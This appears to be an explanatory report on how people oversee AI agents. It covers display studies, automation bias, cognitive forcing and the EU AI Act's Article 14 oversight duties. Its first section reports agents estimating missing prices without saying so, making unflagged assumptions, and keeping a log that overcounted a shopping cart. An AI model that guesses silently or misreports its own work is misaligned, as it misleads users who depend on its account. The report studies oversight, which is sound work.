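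In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could watch it work, read a log of its actions, look at screenshots and take control. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. The faults were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium comparisons, the agent couldn't find the child ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant believed the log's count of three items in the shopping cart, although there were only two.

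Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. Participants found 39% of the errors with it.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. Participants found 52%.
- The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, along with assumptions the agent had made. Participants found 65%.

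The comparison between displays is rough because each came with different tasks and participants spent longest with the specification. Participants who missed errors often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most. But an agent can carry out a step badly even when the series of steps is sensible.

The third study compared the original log with a new display built around the specification. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant part of the log and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

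| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Errors found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the overall accuracy, and the numbers of errors found can be calculated from their published averages. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants wrongly rejected with the original display. Participants found no more errors with the new display, but they found them faster and were more confident when they missed one. The study had only 12 participants, so the true effects on speed and confidence could be close to zero.

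The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the new display showed a green tick. The checklist made the agent's account quicker to read but added no independent evidence. Participants could also open a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Few people would do this in everyday use.

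### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts people before they accept an AI's suggestion, for instance by making them commit to their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the obvious one. The paper also reports that in earlier research, the versions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating.

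Forcing doesn't always work, even when people tolerate it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes that forcing reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

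Forcing has to overcome people's tendency to follow wrong advice, which some experiments test by giving wrong advice deliberately. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which helped to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Skill helped, as it did for the programmers supervising a coding agent, but experts still followed many wrong suggestions.

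Paying people to be accurate isn't enough either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% with it. Paying for accuracy raised the score with the model to 16%. The payment evidently made some people more careful, but the score was still lower than without the model.

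Forcing is harder to apply to an agent, because a user can't sort several hundred files just to compare results. But they could write down how many invoices they expect before they read the agent's report. A user who has written "214" should be less likely to revise the number when the agent reports 212, though this is a prediction, since the tests above involved advice and not finished work.

Checking would be easier still if the software did the counting. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. An agent's display could meet that condition by showing how many files a separate program counted before and after the job. Unlike the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display, these counts would give the user evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account.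 A count would reveal a lost invoice but not one filed in the wrong folder, so each kind of fault needs its own check.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty only for "high-risk" AI systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. Some AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery is also covered. Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk. The article would probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not to one that sorts a person's downloads.

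Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Some safeguards may be built into the system, and others may be left to the deployer. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
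- remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system safely to a halt with a stop button or similar procedure

None of this applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The stand-alone systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the date a few days beforehand.

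The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relaxed a separate duty to educate staff. Companies that provide or deploy AI previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They must now take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU explained that strict obligations didn't suit every company and created extra work, especially for small ones.

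### Whether awareness can meet the duty

The article's general requirement is that people can oversee the system effectively, and awareness of automation bias is one item on its list. A provider could reasonably argue that a notice or a short course satisfies that item, because the clause requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. But the evidence gives little reason to think that awareness makes oversight effective. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, people explicitly told to be sceptical still accepted 44% of wrong suggestions. They were sorting images for a small bonus, not doing professional work with legal duties, but many of the professional radiologists in Dratsch's study also followed wrong suggestions.

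Mitchell and colleagues make a related criticism of oversight rules in general. They think these rules set out what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of faults an overseer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement like this.

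One way to test it would be to plant known faults among an overseer's ordinary cases and record objections to both faulty and sound work. The test would need to be fairly large, because if overseers caught 13 of 20 planted faults, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. If they caught 130 of 200, the range would narrow to between 58% and 71%. The faults would also have to resemble the ones the system makes, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed some kinds of silent defect far more often than others.

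One requirement in Article 14 does change the task. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person would accept 45% of wrong matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept about 20% of wrong matches (0.45 × 0.45). If the AI's suggestion misled them in the same way, the figure could be as high as 45%. The second person therefore helps most when they judge the images before seeing the AI's suggestion or their colleague's decision. The article doesn't require that order, and it lets EU or national law waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule would be disproportionate.

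Awareness training could also increase an overseer's share of the blame, because a trained overseer will find it harder to argue that a mistake was unforeseeable. Blame leakage might then increase that share further.

### Education or design

The best argument for public education is that users know things that designers don't. The aquarium in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study charged Washington residents different prices, and the agent assumed that the user lived elsewhere. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. No general-purpose display could have determined which assumption was right, but a user in the habit of looking for assumptions could have corrected it in a few seconds. Education also reaches people who use agents at home, where Article 14 would seldom apply, and they can apply what they learn to other products.

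Design safeguards don't depend on users remembering them. A lesson can lose its effect when people are bored, hurried or have seen a run of good results, and in the programming experiment even the alertness that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after one success. If an agent can't permanently delete files, or a backup exists, the user is protected on the fiftieth request as well as the first, whether they think the agent is a colleague, a liar or a database. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add well-placed pauses, and deployers to rotate overseers and teach them to recognise their own fatigue, though they haven't tested these measures.

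For actions that nobody can undo, the case for relying on design is stronger than the case for warnings or lessons, because the evidence that those help people catch faults is so mixed. Education seems more useful for faults that only the user could recognise, especially if it teaches people to count the files or open the source rather than a theory of what a language model is. The workshop in France taught both the theory and the checks, so it can't show whether practising these checks would have worked without the theory.

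Users still need good judgement because they can switch off many of the protections designed into an agent, as people do when they turn on automatic approval. Some may have good reasons, and others may believe the agent will still ask before doing anything drastic.
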